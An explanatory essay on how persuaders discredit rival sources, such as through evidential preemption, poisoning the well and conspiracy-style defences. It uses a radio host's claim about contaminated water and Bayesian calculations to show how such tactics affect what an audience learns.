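# How Persuaders Discredit Rival Sources, and What It Does to an Audience's Ability to Learn

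## What it means to attack a rival source

Source discrediting means giving an audience reasons, true or false, to think that a rival source is incompetent, dishonest or under someone else's control. A rival source is any person or institution whose reports contradict the speaker's claim or support others who contradict it. Discrediting a source is sometimes justified. Broadcasters, politicians and sect leaders do it, scientists do it to one another, and a chatbot can do it too.

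Imagine a radio host who tells listeners that their town's water is contaminated. He warns them that the laboratory, the newspaper and the doctors will call it safe, and says the water company pays all of them. A week later the laboratory publishes tests that show nothing wrong, the doctors agree, and the newspaper prints the story. A listener who believed the host now has three reports against him, but he has already given her a reason to ignore each one. The philosopher Endre Begby uses the term "evidential preemption" for making a claim while warning that others will contradict it. Nothing in this example settles whether the host is right about the water or the payments.

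### Testimony, credence and reliability

Hardly anyone in the town can test water, so the listener has to rely on testimony. Testimony is someone telling her that something is so, in speech, print or any other medium, as a reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that people get much of what they know about history, science and politics this way. The host's claim about the water and the laboratory's report are both testimony. The host's claim about the payments is too, though this is easy to overlook because it sounds like background to the dispute. The listener probably can't check that claim either.

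Her credence is her degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. To use illustrative numbers, suppose the broadcast has brought her credence in contamination to 0.5, meaning she thinks it as likely as not. If she trusts the laboratory, its report might lower her credence to 0.05. But if she thinks the laboratory would have called the water safe whatever it found, the report should leave her credence at 0.5.

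The difference lies in the source's reliability, meaning how closely its reports follow the truth on the matter in question. A laboratory can be unreliable because its technicians are careless, because its director lies, or because the water company decides which results are published. Reliability also varies with the subject. Friends who report accurately on their own taste in music may be much less accurate about politics, and a laboratory that distorts its water results for a client might still do excellent work on soil.

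Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before she may take someone's word. Reductionists, following David Hume, require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons cannot rest on other testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that she may believe what people tell her unless she has reason not to. The two camps disagree about whether she may believe a stranger who volunteers last night's score, but they agree that she may believe a friend she knows to be a reliable sports reporter.

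The dispute matters less in the water case than one might expect, because both camps hold that a hearer is justified in believing testimony only if she has no good, unanswered reason to think it false or unlikely to be true. If the listener has decent grounds for believing the charge that the company pays the laboratory for its verdict, she has such a reason, and on either theory she loses her justification for believing the laboratory.

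An old objection to reductionism helps explain why the host chose these targets. If I check Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, I must eventually return to Alice or find a fourth person. In practice, people do check sources against one another. A listener who doubted the laboratory would normally ask her doctor or wait to see what the newspaper found, but the host has targeted all three.

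### Rebutting and undercutting

Evidence can count against a belief in two ways, for which the standard terms are the philosopher John Pollock's "rebutting" and "undercutting". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example of each. In the first, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. This is rebutting evidence because it counts against the claim itself. In the second, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red on an assembly line, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them to show up hairline cracks. This is undercutting evidence because it counts against the link between how the widgets look and what colour they are. The visitor has lost his reason for thinking they are red but has gained no reason for thinking they are any other colour.

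In the town, the laboratory's tests rebut the host's claim, and the host's charge about the payments undercuts the tests. Taken alone, the charge is not evidence of what is in the water. If it is true, it leaves the listener with only the evidence she had before the laboratory reported.

Concluding that the water must be bad because the company pays the laboratory treats an undercutter as if it were a rebutter. The inference can be reasonable if the company bribed the laboratory, since it presumably has something to hide. An ordinary fee for routine testing would not support the inference, and "paid by the water company" could describe either a fee or a bribe.

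### A message with an answer for everyone

Suppose the host goes beyond the claim and the charge. He plays a call from a woman whose tap ran brown, explains that official tests miss the problem because the company picks the sampling days, and only then says who is on the company's payroll. He has supported his claim, answered the objection his audience was most likely to hear, and explained why those who disagree should not be believed. This report calls a message that does all three *argumentatively complete*. The term is not established in the literature, and it describes what a message covers, not how good it is. A doctor who warns a patient off a quack cure might cite the failed trials, explain why a few grateful customers prove little, and mention that the seller earns money on every bottle. Her message is also complete, and the patient is right to accept it.

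The American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh built messages of this kind, according to research by Jamieson and Cappella that Nguyen (2018) draws on in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. On their account, Limbaugh gave his followers a counter-explanation for every contrary view, and these explanations also undermined the integrity of anyone who held such a view. His steady attacks on the "mainstream media" discredited many rival sources at once with his followers.

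### Censorship and bubbles

A censor keeps the laboratory's report from reaching the listener, which the host doesn't need to do. The listener can read the whole report, and he may even read it out on air as proof that he predicted it. His criticism doesn't silence the laboratory either. People do confuse criticism with censorship, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists this confusion among the recently named mistakes in argument.

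The rival source is absent from an information bubble, often without anyone having planned it. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from a circle of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about everything exciting in the New York art scene but could miss his country's slide into fascism. Nobody has told him to distrust political reporters, so he would have no prior reason to dismiss one when he met her. Nguyen counts state censorship among the possible causes of such a bubble. He reserves the term "echo chamber" for a group whose members have been led to distrust outside voices, though a community can have both problems.

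Someone who lacked the laboratory's results because of a censor or a narrow circle of friends can learn from the report once it arrives. The same report would give the host's listener no new information, because the listener already has the results.

### Ad hominem argument and the poisoned well

An ad hominem argument uses something about a person to argue against the view that person is advancing. Textbooks usually distinguish plain abuse, the charge that self-interest or bias motivates someone's position (the "circumstantial" form), and the retort that the critic does the same thing himself. The host's charge is circumstantial. The host also makes it before the opponent has spoken, and a personal attack made that early has an older name, "poisoning the well".

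The phrase "poisoning the well" goes back to a Victorian quarrel. At Christmas 1863 the novelist and Anglican clergyman Charles Kingsley wrote in a magazine review that truth for its own sake "had never been a virtue with the Roman clergy", and he named John Henry Newman, the best-known English convert to Catholicism, as his authority. The Newman Reader's *The Writing of the 'Apologia' (1864)* prints the passage. Newman protested, and Kingsley answered with a pamphlet. Near its end, Kingsley wrote that he now doubted every word Newman might write, because he supposed Newman had adopted the views of Catholic moralists who permitted equivocation, even under oath. He asked how he could tell that Newman's denial was not another equivocation.

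Newman, in *Mr. Kingsley's Method of Disputation*, published in April 1864, called Kingsley's attack on him an attempt "to poison the wells", which he said broke the laws of war. (The website Fallacy Files, in *Poisoning the Well*, traces the image back to the medieval myth that Jews caused the plague by poisoning town wells, but Newman's text speaks only of warfare.) He expected any defence he offered to be turned against him. If he sounded natural, Kingsley would call it art concealing art. Kingsley would dismiss warmth as play-acting and calm as the mark of a smooth hypocrite, and if Newman cleared up every difficulty, the neatness of his answers would look suspicious. Newman concluded, "The more triumphant are my statements, the more certain will be my defeat."

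Newman describes something worse than a loss of credit, because a good answer would count against him instead of merely being ignored. Kingsley's premise was still relevant, since a man's denials deserve less weight if he thinks equivocation is permissible. But Kingsley had thin evidence for the premise and used it in a way that left Newman no reply that could clear him. Newman did not expect the trick to work. He trusted readers to believe a man who had been "so long before the eyes of the world", relying on a track record that Kingsley did not control. Newman also attacked Kingsley as a source, calling his mode of arguing "actually dishonest", but he backed the charge with a dozen numbered quotations that readers could look up.

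Later theorists have disagreed about who is wronged. The argumentation theorist Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, analyses the tactic as a way to silence an opponent, violating her right to argue a question both sides have agreed to discuss. This account fits Newman well but the town less well, since the host and the laboratory never agreed to discuss anything and the person at risk is a third party, the listener. Fallacy Files describes poisoning the well as a trap that tempts listeners into a mistake of their own, such as dismissing a dentist's case against fluoridated water because fluoride would cost him business.

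### When the attack is fair

Epistemologists have a stock example in which discrediting a witness is the right way to get at the truth. An observer sees Tom Grabit slip a library book under his coat. Tom's mother says that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin, John, was at the library. Her testimony should make the observer doubt that he saw Tom. But she is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. Anyone who tells the observer this is attacking a source, and the attack lets him go back to believing that he saw Tom take the book.

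In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock takes a fallacy to be a mistake in reasoning that people commit fairly often and that tends to deceive. By this definition, a move that is sometimes legitimate is not a fallacy. Pointing to a speaker's interests is often legitimate because it warns the audience to examine the argument more closely. Treating those interests as proof that the claim is false would be a mistake, but Hitchcock thinks real arguers do not make it.

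The first half of this is persuasive, but the second is shakier, as one of his own examples shows. At a public talk in 2005, the Canadian government scientist Howard Barker claimed on a slide that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock asked what the audience should conclude, and Barker replied that the critics were "not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". Hitchcock later suggested by e-mail that such remarks serve as a warning to scrutinise the argument carefully, and Barker then agreed that this had been his point. It may have been, but Hitchcock was the one who proposed this milder reading, and nobody asked the audience what they had concluded.

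The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on fallacies includes a case like the town's. Factory owners produce studies showing that their pollution is within the law, and people reject the studies as self-serving. The studies may still be sound. This is compatible with Hitchcock's point, because the owners' interest is a reason to check the studies but can't replace checking them. The entry also describes the work of Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who argue that an argument's strength depends on its content rather than its form. Two attacks of the same form can then differ greatly in strength, depending on how probable the accusation is and how much it bears on the claim.

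Whether an attack on a source is fair depends largely on whether it is relevant to what is being judged. Scientific American gives the example of a critic who reminds filmgoers, before they have seen a Tom Cruise film, that Cruise is a Scientologist. His religion has no bearing on how well he acts, whereas knowing who funds a laboratory helps readers judge how much to trust its report.

The host's charge is of a legitimate kind, but we still need to ask whether it is true and how much it would explain. It is more plausible for some of his three targets than for others. A water company may well pay a laboratory to test its water, and it may buy advertising in the local newspaper. A listener could check both claims, and if true they would justify some caution. Paying every doctor in town would be much harder to arrange and to keep quiet. Because the host accuses all three in a single sentence,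 a listener who finds that he is right about the laboratory may accept the rest without noticing that it needs separate evidence.

The host's attack raises three questions. Does it change what it is reasonable for the listener to believe about the water? Does it change what she actually believes, given that people can ignore a sound warning and accept a baseless one? And if the charge turns out to be false, can anyone undo the change when she no longer believes the people best placed to correct her?

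## How a message reduces the weight of contrary reports

The more the listener expects the laboratory to call the water safe even if it is bad, the less a "safe" verdict should change her mind. A speaker who wants to protect a claim can influence that expectation in four ways. He can lower her trust in each rival, persuade her that the rivals all act together, persuade her that a guilty party would be quicker to deny the charge than an innocent one, or explain in advance why one of the rivals might break ranks. Simple arithmetic with made-up numbers for the town can show the effect of each.

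Suppose the broadcast has left her with a credence of 0.70 that the water is contaminated. Her odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, are then 7 to 3. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence on new evidence, she should divide those odds by the report's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the water is safe divided by its probability if the water is contaminated. If the ratio is 1, her credence doesn't change.

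She thinks a rival is one of two kinds. A reliable rival gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and a paid rival says "safe" whatever is in the water. Her trust in a rival, *t*, is the probability she gives to its being reliable. If the water is contaminated, a "safe" report comes either from a reliable rival making a mistake or from a paid one, with a total probability of 0.1*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 − 0.9*t*. If the water is safe, the probability is 0.9*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 − 0.1*t*. A "safe" report therefore favours safety by a ratio of

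(1 − 0.1*t*) / (1 − 0.9*t*).

### Lowering trust in one rival

For a listener who trusts the laboratory at 0.9, the ratio is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. One "safe" report lowers her probability that the water is unsafe from 0.70 to 0.33. If the host has reduced her trust to 0.2, the ratio is 0.98/0.82, or about 1.2, and the same report lowers that probability only to 0.66.

The report also changes her opinion of the laboratory. She already thought the water was probably bad, so a laboratory that calls it safe looks more like one on the payroll, and her trust falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The host doesn't have to repeat his charge for this to happen. (A listener who began at 0.90 would come down too, but only to 0.75.)

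Nothing here is irrational so far. If four in five laboratories in this position really were paid, 0.66 would be the correct credence. Her credence is justified only if she had good grounds for moving from 0.9 to 0.2.

The kind of fault the host alleges also matters. A paid rival never reports "contaminated", so if the laboratory does, she knows it is reliable. The report then counts at its full strength of 9 to 1 and raises her credence to 0.95, however little she trusted the laboratory beforehand. If the host had instead called the laboratory careless, an unreliable laboratory would be one that picks its verdict by tossing a coin. At a trust of 0.2, a "safe" report would then move her credence to 0.63 and a "contaminated" report would move it only to 0.76. An accusation of carelessness therefore weakens the laboratory's reports in both directions, while an accusation of corruption weakens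 only those that contradict the host and lets him use any that agree with him.

### Tying the rivals together

One distrusted report has little effect, but several should add up. If five rivals say "safe" and each one's honesty is independent of the others', the listener applies the ratio of 1.2 five times. Her estimate then falls to 0.49, even at a trust of 0.2.

The host blocks this by saying that one company pays all of them. She now thinks that either all five are honest, with probability 0.2, or all five are paid, with probability 0.8. If the water is contaminated, five honest testers would hardly ever all report "safe", so the probability of five "safe" reports is 0.80, the probability that the testers are paid. If the water is safe, the probability is 0.80 plus 0.2 × 0.9⁵, or 0.92. The ratio is 1.15, and her credence after the five reports is 0.67.

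| Trust in the rivals | After one "safe" report | After five, each rival's honesty separate | After five, all honest or all paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | below 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Linking rival sources does the most damage when people trust them. A listener whose trust in the sources is 0.9 should be almost certain that the water is safe after five separate reports. If she accepts that the five sources are either all honest or all paid, her confidence that the water is safe reaches only 0.27, even though she still thinks they are nine times as likely to be honest as paid. A host facing well-respected institutions can do more by linking them than by discrediting any one of them.

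At a trust of 0.2, five reports from a tied group leave her slightly *more* confident of contamination than a single report does. Honest testers sometimes make mistakes, so five of them testing clean water would all say "safe" only 59% of the time, whereas a paid group would always do so. Agreement among all five is therefore a mild sign of payment, and as more unanimous reports arrive, her credence rises back towards 0.70. This effect depends on honest testers making their mistakes independently. If they all use the same good method and seldom err, their agreement isn't suspicious.

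Nguyen describes this move as treating independent people as if they all spoke for one source, as when someone claims that all climate scientists get their views from one place. He also describes the opposite mistake, which people make about their own side. Someone who picks advisers because they like the Paleo diet, and then grows more confident in the diet because they agree on it, is treating them as independent when she selected them for agreeing. A member of an echo chamber can make both mistakes at once, giving too much weight to agreement inside the group and too little to agreement outside it.

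Sometimes one source does depend on another. If the town's newspaper just reprinted the laboratory's press release, its story adds almost no evidence, and the host would be right to say so. Nguyen compares such repetition to reading the same headline in several copies of one newspaper. But people who rely on others can still add some weight. Most scientists who accept climate change haven't analysed the data themselves but trust the specialists who have. Nguyen, following the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, thinks their agreement still counts for something, because they have good reasons for choosing whom to trust. The town's doctors may have similarly good reasons for trusting the laboratory.

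### Making a denial count as confirmation

Besides weakening "safe" reports, the host can make them count in his favour by convincing the listener that a paid rival is more likely to deny a true charge than a false one. Suppose she thinks a paid rival always denies contamination when the water is contaminated, but when it is safe denies contamination only 60% of the time and otherwise says nothing. At a trust of 0.2, the probability of a denial is then 0.82 if the water is contaminated and 0.66 if it is safe. One denial *raises* her credence in contamination from 0.70 to 0.74. Denials from five rivals, each of whose honesty is independent of the others', would raise it to 0.87.

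The host can make a denial support him only once he has destroyed most of her trust in the rival. With these figures, she must put the chance that the rival is honest below one in three. She must also believe that a paid rival would deny a false charge only 60% of the time, which is strange because an innocent company has every reason to deny poisoning a town. If she thinks the figure is above 80%, a denial is again weak evidence that the water is safe.

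Nguyen calls an arrangement of this kind a "disagreement-reinforcement mechanism", and says every plausible real echo chamber he has come across has some version of it. His toy example is a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group. The leader says the ghosts hate the group for knowing about them, so outsiders will call it a cult and its members lunatics. In Nguyen's account, Begby's evidential preemption neutralises the outsiders' testimony and also gives followers some reason to trust the leader more, because he correctly predicted what outsiders would say.

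The host correctly predicted that the laboratory would call the town's water safe, but this should barely increase listeners' trust in him. If he is right about both the water and the payments, the laboratory is certain to say "safe". If he is wrong about both, an honest laboratory is testing clean water and will still say "safe" 90% of the time. The successful prediction therefore favours the host by a ratio of only 1 to 0.9. Listeners who are impressed by it have forgotten that his opponents would have predicted the same report. He would deserve real credit only if the prediction were specific and surprising, for example if he had named the day and amount of a payment that later came to light.

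Karl Popper used the term "reinforced dogmatism" for a doctrine that turns criticism into support. Dicken, in *Factual, But Not Truthful*, describes Popper's complaint about psychoanalysis, where a patient who doesn't behave as the diagnosis implies is "in denial" about having the condition. If both expected and unexpected behavior support the diagnosis, the analyst could have raised his credence before meeting the patient. This violates Bayes' rule, because a person's credence now must equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. So if one possible observation would raise her credence, another must lower it.

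A listener who treats a denial as evidence for a charge must treat some other response as evidence against it, and in her case that response is silence. Her assumptions imply that only a paid rival facing a false charge stays silent, so a refusal to comment should convince her that the water is safe. Oswald and Herman's *Argumentation, Conspiracy and the Moon* draws on the social psychologist Jovan Byford to list typical features of conspiracy rhetoric, including asking questions about an ongoing investigation and treating the lack of answers as a cover-up. A speaker can reasonably treat either denial or silence as suspicious, but not both if those are his rivals' only possible responses.

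### Explaining dissent in advance

Suppose now that four of the five rivals call the water safe and one agrees with the host that it is contaminated. This is the worst possible result for the host if his listener believes that the five are either all honest or all paid. A paid group never says "contaminated", so she concludes that all five are honest, and four of them found nothing wrong. Her credence that the water is contaminated falls from 0.70 to about 0.003.

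The host can prevent this by saying beforehand that the company will let one critic through for the sake of appearances. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a paid group would do this whatever the state of the water, the split verdict lowers her probability only to 0.64. Even if she puts that chance at one in a hundred, she ends at 0.20 instead of 0.003.

The persuader can do even better by describing the dissenter as a whistleblower. If a paid group leaks one time in four when it has something to hide, and one time in twenty when it doesn't, the same four-to-one verdict against the persuader raises the listener's credence to 0.82.

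Allowing for a token critic makes the speaker's story slightly less effective against a unanimous verdict, because a story that permits both unanimous and split verdicts gives each a lower probability. With the one-in-four version, five unanimous "safe" reports from the tied group would take her to 0.66, while the simpler story of a group that never wavers would have kept her at 0.67. The difference is so small that a speaker would be foolish to leave out the token critic.

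Believers often explain away a contrary report only after it appears. *The warped epistemology of conspiracy theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) describes the usual explanations. Someone planted the physical evidence, someone bribed the eyewitness, and a reputable newspaper that investigates and finds no plot must be part of it. Believers add whoever disagrees to the list of conspirators. Nguyen gives a real case from Pizzagate, the false story that a Washington pizza restaurant was the site of a child-trafficking ring connected to Hillary Clinton. Edgar Welch, a member of the online forum where the story grew, went into the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate. He concluded that it held no captive children and gave himself up to the police. He was about as credible a witness as the forum could have had, since he had believed the story and risked his freedom to check it. Forum members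 decided that he was a paid actor and took this as further proof of how powerful the conspirators were.

Under Bayes' rule, a listener should judge an explanation for dissent by how probable it was before the dissent gave her a reason to want it, even if she thinks of it only afterwards. If a forum member would have put the chance that Welch was an actor at one in a thousand the day before Welch set out, the member should work from that figure afterwards. This is hard to do honestly, and a host who supplies the explanation early spares his audience from having to invent one under pressure.

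### What the protection costs

Each assumption that protects the claim makes the whole story less probable at the outset. The listener starts with a credence of 0.70 that the water is contaminated. If the chance that the rivals are paid is 0.8 whether or not the water is contaminated, the chance that both are true is 0.56. Suppose she gives an even chance to each of three further assumptions: that a single payer controls all the rivals, that the payer tends to leave false charges unanswered, and that it would allow a token critic. The probability of the complete story is then 0.07. A listener who finds the story more convincing because it explains so much is mistaken, at least before she considers any of the evidence.

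Her credence in the contamination alone is still 0.70, because the water can be bad even if the rest of the story is false. When the reports arrive, an assumption about their sources should protect that belief only to the extent that she has reason to accept the assumption. If she thinks it equally likely that the five rivals are tied together or separately paid, five "safe" reports should lower her credence to 0.60, which is between the 0.49 and 0.67 in the earlier table.

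The charge of payment also needs strong evidence. If a listener starts with odds of nine to one that the laboratory is honest, she needs evidence 36 times as probable if the laboratory is paid as if it is not to reach odds of four to one that it is paid. A bank record might be that strong, but a radio host's word seldom is, because a host whose claims the laboratory is about to contradict has a motive to make the charge whether or not it is true.

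One large conspiracy can also be more probable than several small ones, which may be part of its attraction. If a listener gives each of five rivals a separate one-in-ten chance of being paid, the chance that all five are paid is one in 100,000. If a single company pays either all of them or none, the chance might be one in ten. But that company would need a great deal of money, reach and luck in keeping secrets. The listener should take this into account when setting the probability, and lower it each time the host claims that another institution is being paid.

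In *Here be Dragons*, a study of pseudoscience that builds on work with the philosopher Johan Braeckman, Boudry (2011) treats conspiracy thinking as one of five ways a belief system deflects criticism. The others include shifting the meaning of a claim, changing the rules for testing it, and keeping an escape clause that nobody can inspect. He and Braeckman distinguish an *immunizing strategy*, an argument a defender brings in from outside to save the system, from an *epistemic defence mechanism*, a part of the system itself that has the same effect. When the host explains away an awkward test on Tuesday's programme, he is using an immunizing strategy. Once his listeners believe that the company controls every tester in the county, that belief is a defence mechanism, and they can dismiss such tests without his help.

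A story protected in this way can still be true. Real conspirators also bribe witnesses, plant evidence and deny everything, and an investigator who dropped her suspicions at the first denial would never catch them. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during the party's rise would have done well to believe that most people around him were corrupt, untrustworthy and out to undermine his true beliefs. Someone inside an echo chamber holds very similar beliefs, and Nguyen thinks the way she reasons from them is surprisingly close to rational. In his view, the fault lies in how she came to distrust others, because an echo chamber discredits people for being outsiders, regardless of how reliable they are.

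### When the same report moves two people apart

A neighbour also starts at 0.70 but still trusts the laboratory at 0.9. She agrees with the listener that a paid laboratory would deny a true charge every time and a false one only 60% of the time. When the laboratory issues its denial, the listener goes up to 0.74 and the neighbour comes down to 0.34. They applied the same rule and agreed about how honest and paid laboratories behave, so they moved in opposite directions only because they trusted this laboratory to different degrees.

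In the best-known example of this kind of result, a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side became more convinced of its view. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly could have done the same, although psychologists long regarded such results as a plain sign of irrationality.

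They imagine Alice, who has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters and only 0.2 that most experts agree with her. She thinks studies get the correct result 90% of the time when the experts are right about deterrence. When the experts are wrong, she thinks their bias offsets the facts, so a study is equally likely to come out either way. She then reads one study on each side. Two conflicting studies would be fairly unusual if the experts were right, so the conflict suggests that they are wrong. Since she thinks they probably reject deterrence, this suggests to her that deterrence is real, and her credence rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob starts with the opposite opinions, and the same studies lower his credence from 0.20 to 0.12.

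A single study still moves Alice in the direction it points. If she reads only the one against deterrence, her confidence drops to 0.67, and it recovers when she reads the other. This matches most of the step-by-step changes that Lord and his colleagues recorded, except that supporters who read the unfavourable study second became slightly more confident instead of less. The original report gave no measure of variance, so it is hard to know whether that increase is meaningful.

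Two people can split this way only if they think something besides the truth of the claim affects the reports, such as expert bias or the host's payroll, and they disagree about it. If they think the reports depend only on whether the claim is true, and they agree on how, their beliefs must move in the same direction, whatever they believed at the start. To test how special the circumstances have to be, Jern and colleagues drew the probabilities at random, 20,000 times for each arrangement they tried. The two simulated people diverged in between 4.8% and 11.7% of trials, so the effect doesn't require carefully chosen probabilities.

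Another of their reconstructions resembles the host's trick with denials. In 1975 Daniel Batson had religious believers and sceptics read a story in which church leaders covered up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. The sceptics became less religious and the believers more so. Jern and colleagues suppose that believers expect true followers of Jesus to have their faith challenged often. On this view the story is one more challenge, and with the figures they choose, a believer's credence rises from 0.82 to 0.87 while a sceptic's falls from 0.18 to 0.14. The calculation is correct, but it counts the story only as an instance of hostility to Christians and ignores the story's claims about the evidence. A believer who gave those claims any weight would have less reason to become more confident. Jern and colleagues claim only that their reconstructions are plausible accounts that the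 old data can't rule out, because nobody knows what the participants were assuming.

In a more controlled experiment of their own, they showed 417 people, recruited online, a chart of how often patients with certain symptoms had each of four diseases, which fell into two classes. Participants judged which class a new patient's disease belonged to and then saw two test results that contradicted each other. In one condition, the result that agreed with the more likely class named a common disease and the opposing result named a rare one. By Bayes' rule, participants should have dismissed the opposing result as an error and become more certain of their first judgment. When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, against 22% in a control condition where the results named only the class. Without that extra question, the most common response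 was to become *less* certain (40%), although more people still became more certain than in the control. The researchers call this "qualified support", which seems fair. People can discount an improbable result for good reasons, but many don't. The task also used invented diseases and involved no accusations, so it doesn't show how people reason when a speaker they like has attacked a source they dislike.

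The defence also does not cover polarization that a person can foresee in herself. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that people's beliefs often drift in directions they could have predicted, which violates the averaging requirement that ruled out the psychoanalyst's diagnosis (the martingale property). In *Rational Polarization*, he argues that no difference in background beliefs or in whom people trust can make such drift rational on standard Bayesian assumptions. He rejects those assumptions because he thinks predictable polarization can be rational. If we keep them, a listener may still end up more confident after hearing the laboratory, but she has made a mistake somewhere if she already knows that she will be more confident *whatever* the laboratory says.

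### Whether enough evidence must win

Distrust might slow learning without preventing it. The statistician Leonard Savage held that anyone who follows Bayes' rule and gives the truth some chance will eventually learn it, provided the evidence is informative. The figures for the town seem to support this. If the rivals' honesty is independent from case to case, a listener who trusts them at 0.9 needs three "safe" reports in a row to bring her credence in contamination below 0.05. At a trust of 0.2, she needs 22.

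However, she reaches that point only if the reports are unanimous, and real ones wouldn't be. Suppose the water is clean and a hundred honest rivals test it. About ninety will report that it is safe, and about ten will mistakenly report that it is contaminated. The listener still believes that four in five rivals are paid, so she divides her odds of contamination by 1.2 for each "safe" report and multiplies them by 9 for each "contaminated" report. Her credence in contamination rises from 0.70 to 0.999, even though the water is clean and all the rivals are honest.

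She went wrong by never reconsidering the figure of four in five. On her assumptions, 2% of the reports should be "contaminated" if the water is clean and 18% if it is not. The actual 10% fits neither, but it is less improbable if the water is bad, so she concludes that it is. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, criticise the standard theory of learning for assuming that people know exactly how the evidence relates to the truth, and never doubt that they know, however badly the evidence fits. To illustrate what sensible people do, they describe a university president who has to approve a promotion. The department tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles in it impress her and five would impress her more, but if the candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt the department's claim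 about the journal.

Letting the listener reconsider removes the absurd result but creates a new problem. If she is unsure how many rivals are honest, a 90% share of "safe" reports could mean either that the water is clean and all the rivals are honest, or that it is contaminated and only one rival in nine is honest. More tests of the same kind would measure the share more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

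The same problem arises with a tied group once the host has explained dissent in advance. Suppose the listener believes that a paid group would plant exactly as many "contaminated" reports as an honest group makes by mistake when testing clean water. As reports showing that pattern accumulate, her credence that the water is contaminated settles at 0.65. A neighbour who also started at 0.70, but with a trust of 0.9, settles at 0.19. More reports would not bring them into agreement.

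Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even a tiny amount of this uncertainty can be enough to cause lasting disagreement. In their example, two people, Ann and Ben, see an endless series of reports on whether the water is safe. Ann is nearly sure that the reports are right about 90% of the time, and Ben that they are right about 88% of the time. Each allows only a narrow range around that figure, plus a very small chance that the reports have nothing to do with the truth. Suppose "safe" makes up 90% of the reports. Ann expected this, so she concludes that the water is safe. Ben thought 90% was impossible for informative reports, so he decides that they are worthless and returns to his original credence. If the share had been 88%, Ben would have learned the truth and Ann would not have. If one starts with a credence of one-third and the other with two-thirds, they finish at least a third apart.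 Before the first report arrives, each is almost certain of learning the truth and almost certain that the other will not.

In general, a person's credence in contamination after endless reports is

1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*) × *R*),

where *p* is her starting credence in contamination, *q* is her starting credence in safety, and *R* is how plausible she found the observed share of "safe" reports on the supposition that the water is safe, divided by how plausible she found it on the supposition that it is contaminated. In the standard theory *R* ends up at zero or grows without limit, so the starting credences no longer matter. Once every share is at least slightly possible on both suppositions, *R* settles at some ordinary number, and where people started continues to affect where they finish.

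The theorem says that for every standard model, *some* vanishingly small uncertainty would produce lasting disagreement, not that every doubt about a source does. The outcome depends largely on how plausible people find shares far from what they expect. Disagreement can last even when the uncertainty is minute if that plausibility falls off slowly, as in heavy-tailed distributions, but it shrinks away with the uncertainty if the plausibility falls off as fast as a bell curve does. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the uncertainty is small, two people's views come close together for a long middle stretch, after the early reports and before fine differences in interpretation start to matter. A town that has a few dozen tests and must decide whether to drink the water may be in that stretch. The host's listeners are less likely to benefit from it, because their doubts about the laboratory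 are large from the beginning.

The calculations so far assume that the listener judges the reports alone, but most people form their view of a newspaper or a laboratory partly from their friends. Horstman, Melatos and Farokhi (2025), in *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies*, model this by treating a media outlet's political slant as the bias of a coin. Everyone in a network sees each toss and updates by Bayes' rule, then shifts part of the way towards the average opinion of their allies. If everyone is persuadable, they all learn the true bias. Even one partisan, who never changes his mind but still exerts pressure on the others, can prevent this. Some of the persuadable people then settle on a false bias, and others swing between the false answer and the true one for as long as the simulation runs. The model is very simple, and the averaging step does not follow from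 Bayes' rule. But the host's listener is in a similar position if she tries to work out whether the laboratory is honest by talking it over with his other regular callers.

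## Whether a warning about rivals is a good reason to discount them

The calculations for the town assumed the listener already thought that four in five rivals were paid. They did not address whether the host's word was a good enough reason to think so. Endre Begby argues that a warning about rivals often does justify discounting them, even when the speaker doesn't question their honesty. His critics reply that such a warning adds nothing to whatever trust the speaker had already earned.

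### Begby's argument

Begby's argument in *Evidential Preemption* (2021) starts from the idea that trusting someone's claim also means trusting his assessment of the evidence. If a hearer is justified in believing the host about the water, she must also be justified in assuming that he formed his view properly, from a large and representative sample of the evidence.

The warning is part of that assessment. When the host adds that the laboratory will call the water safe, he implies that he knows about the contrary view and that it doesn't change the answer. Begby concludes that the hearer can't normally accept the host's claim and reject his warning, because whatever justifies believing the claim also justifies believing the warning. When the laboratory reports, she can treat its verdict as misleading or as something the host has already taken into account. Begby means this as an account of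 what she *ought* to believe, as well as of how people tend to react.

A speaker can warn an audience about a rival by discrediting the source, or by what Begby calls "neutralization", in which the speaker only predicts what the rival will say and asserts the opposite. Neutralization is useful to a speaker who won't be present when the audience hears the other side. *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer 2024) repeats one of Begby's examples, from the American television commentator Bill O'Reilly. In 2015 O'Reilly told viewers that wages had fallen under President Obama and that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited. O'Reilly instead blamed machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business. He didn't call Obama a liar, and he gave no argument against the recession as a cause.

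Begby supports the argument with a point about probability. Evidence tends to change beliefs more when it is surprising. A listener who has been told to expect a "safe" verdict won't be surprised by it, so it should change her belief less than it would have without the warning.

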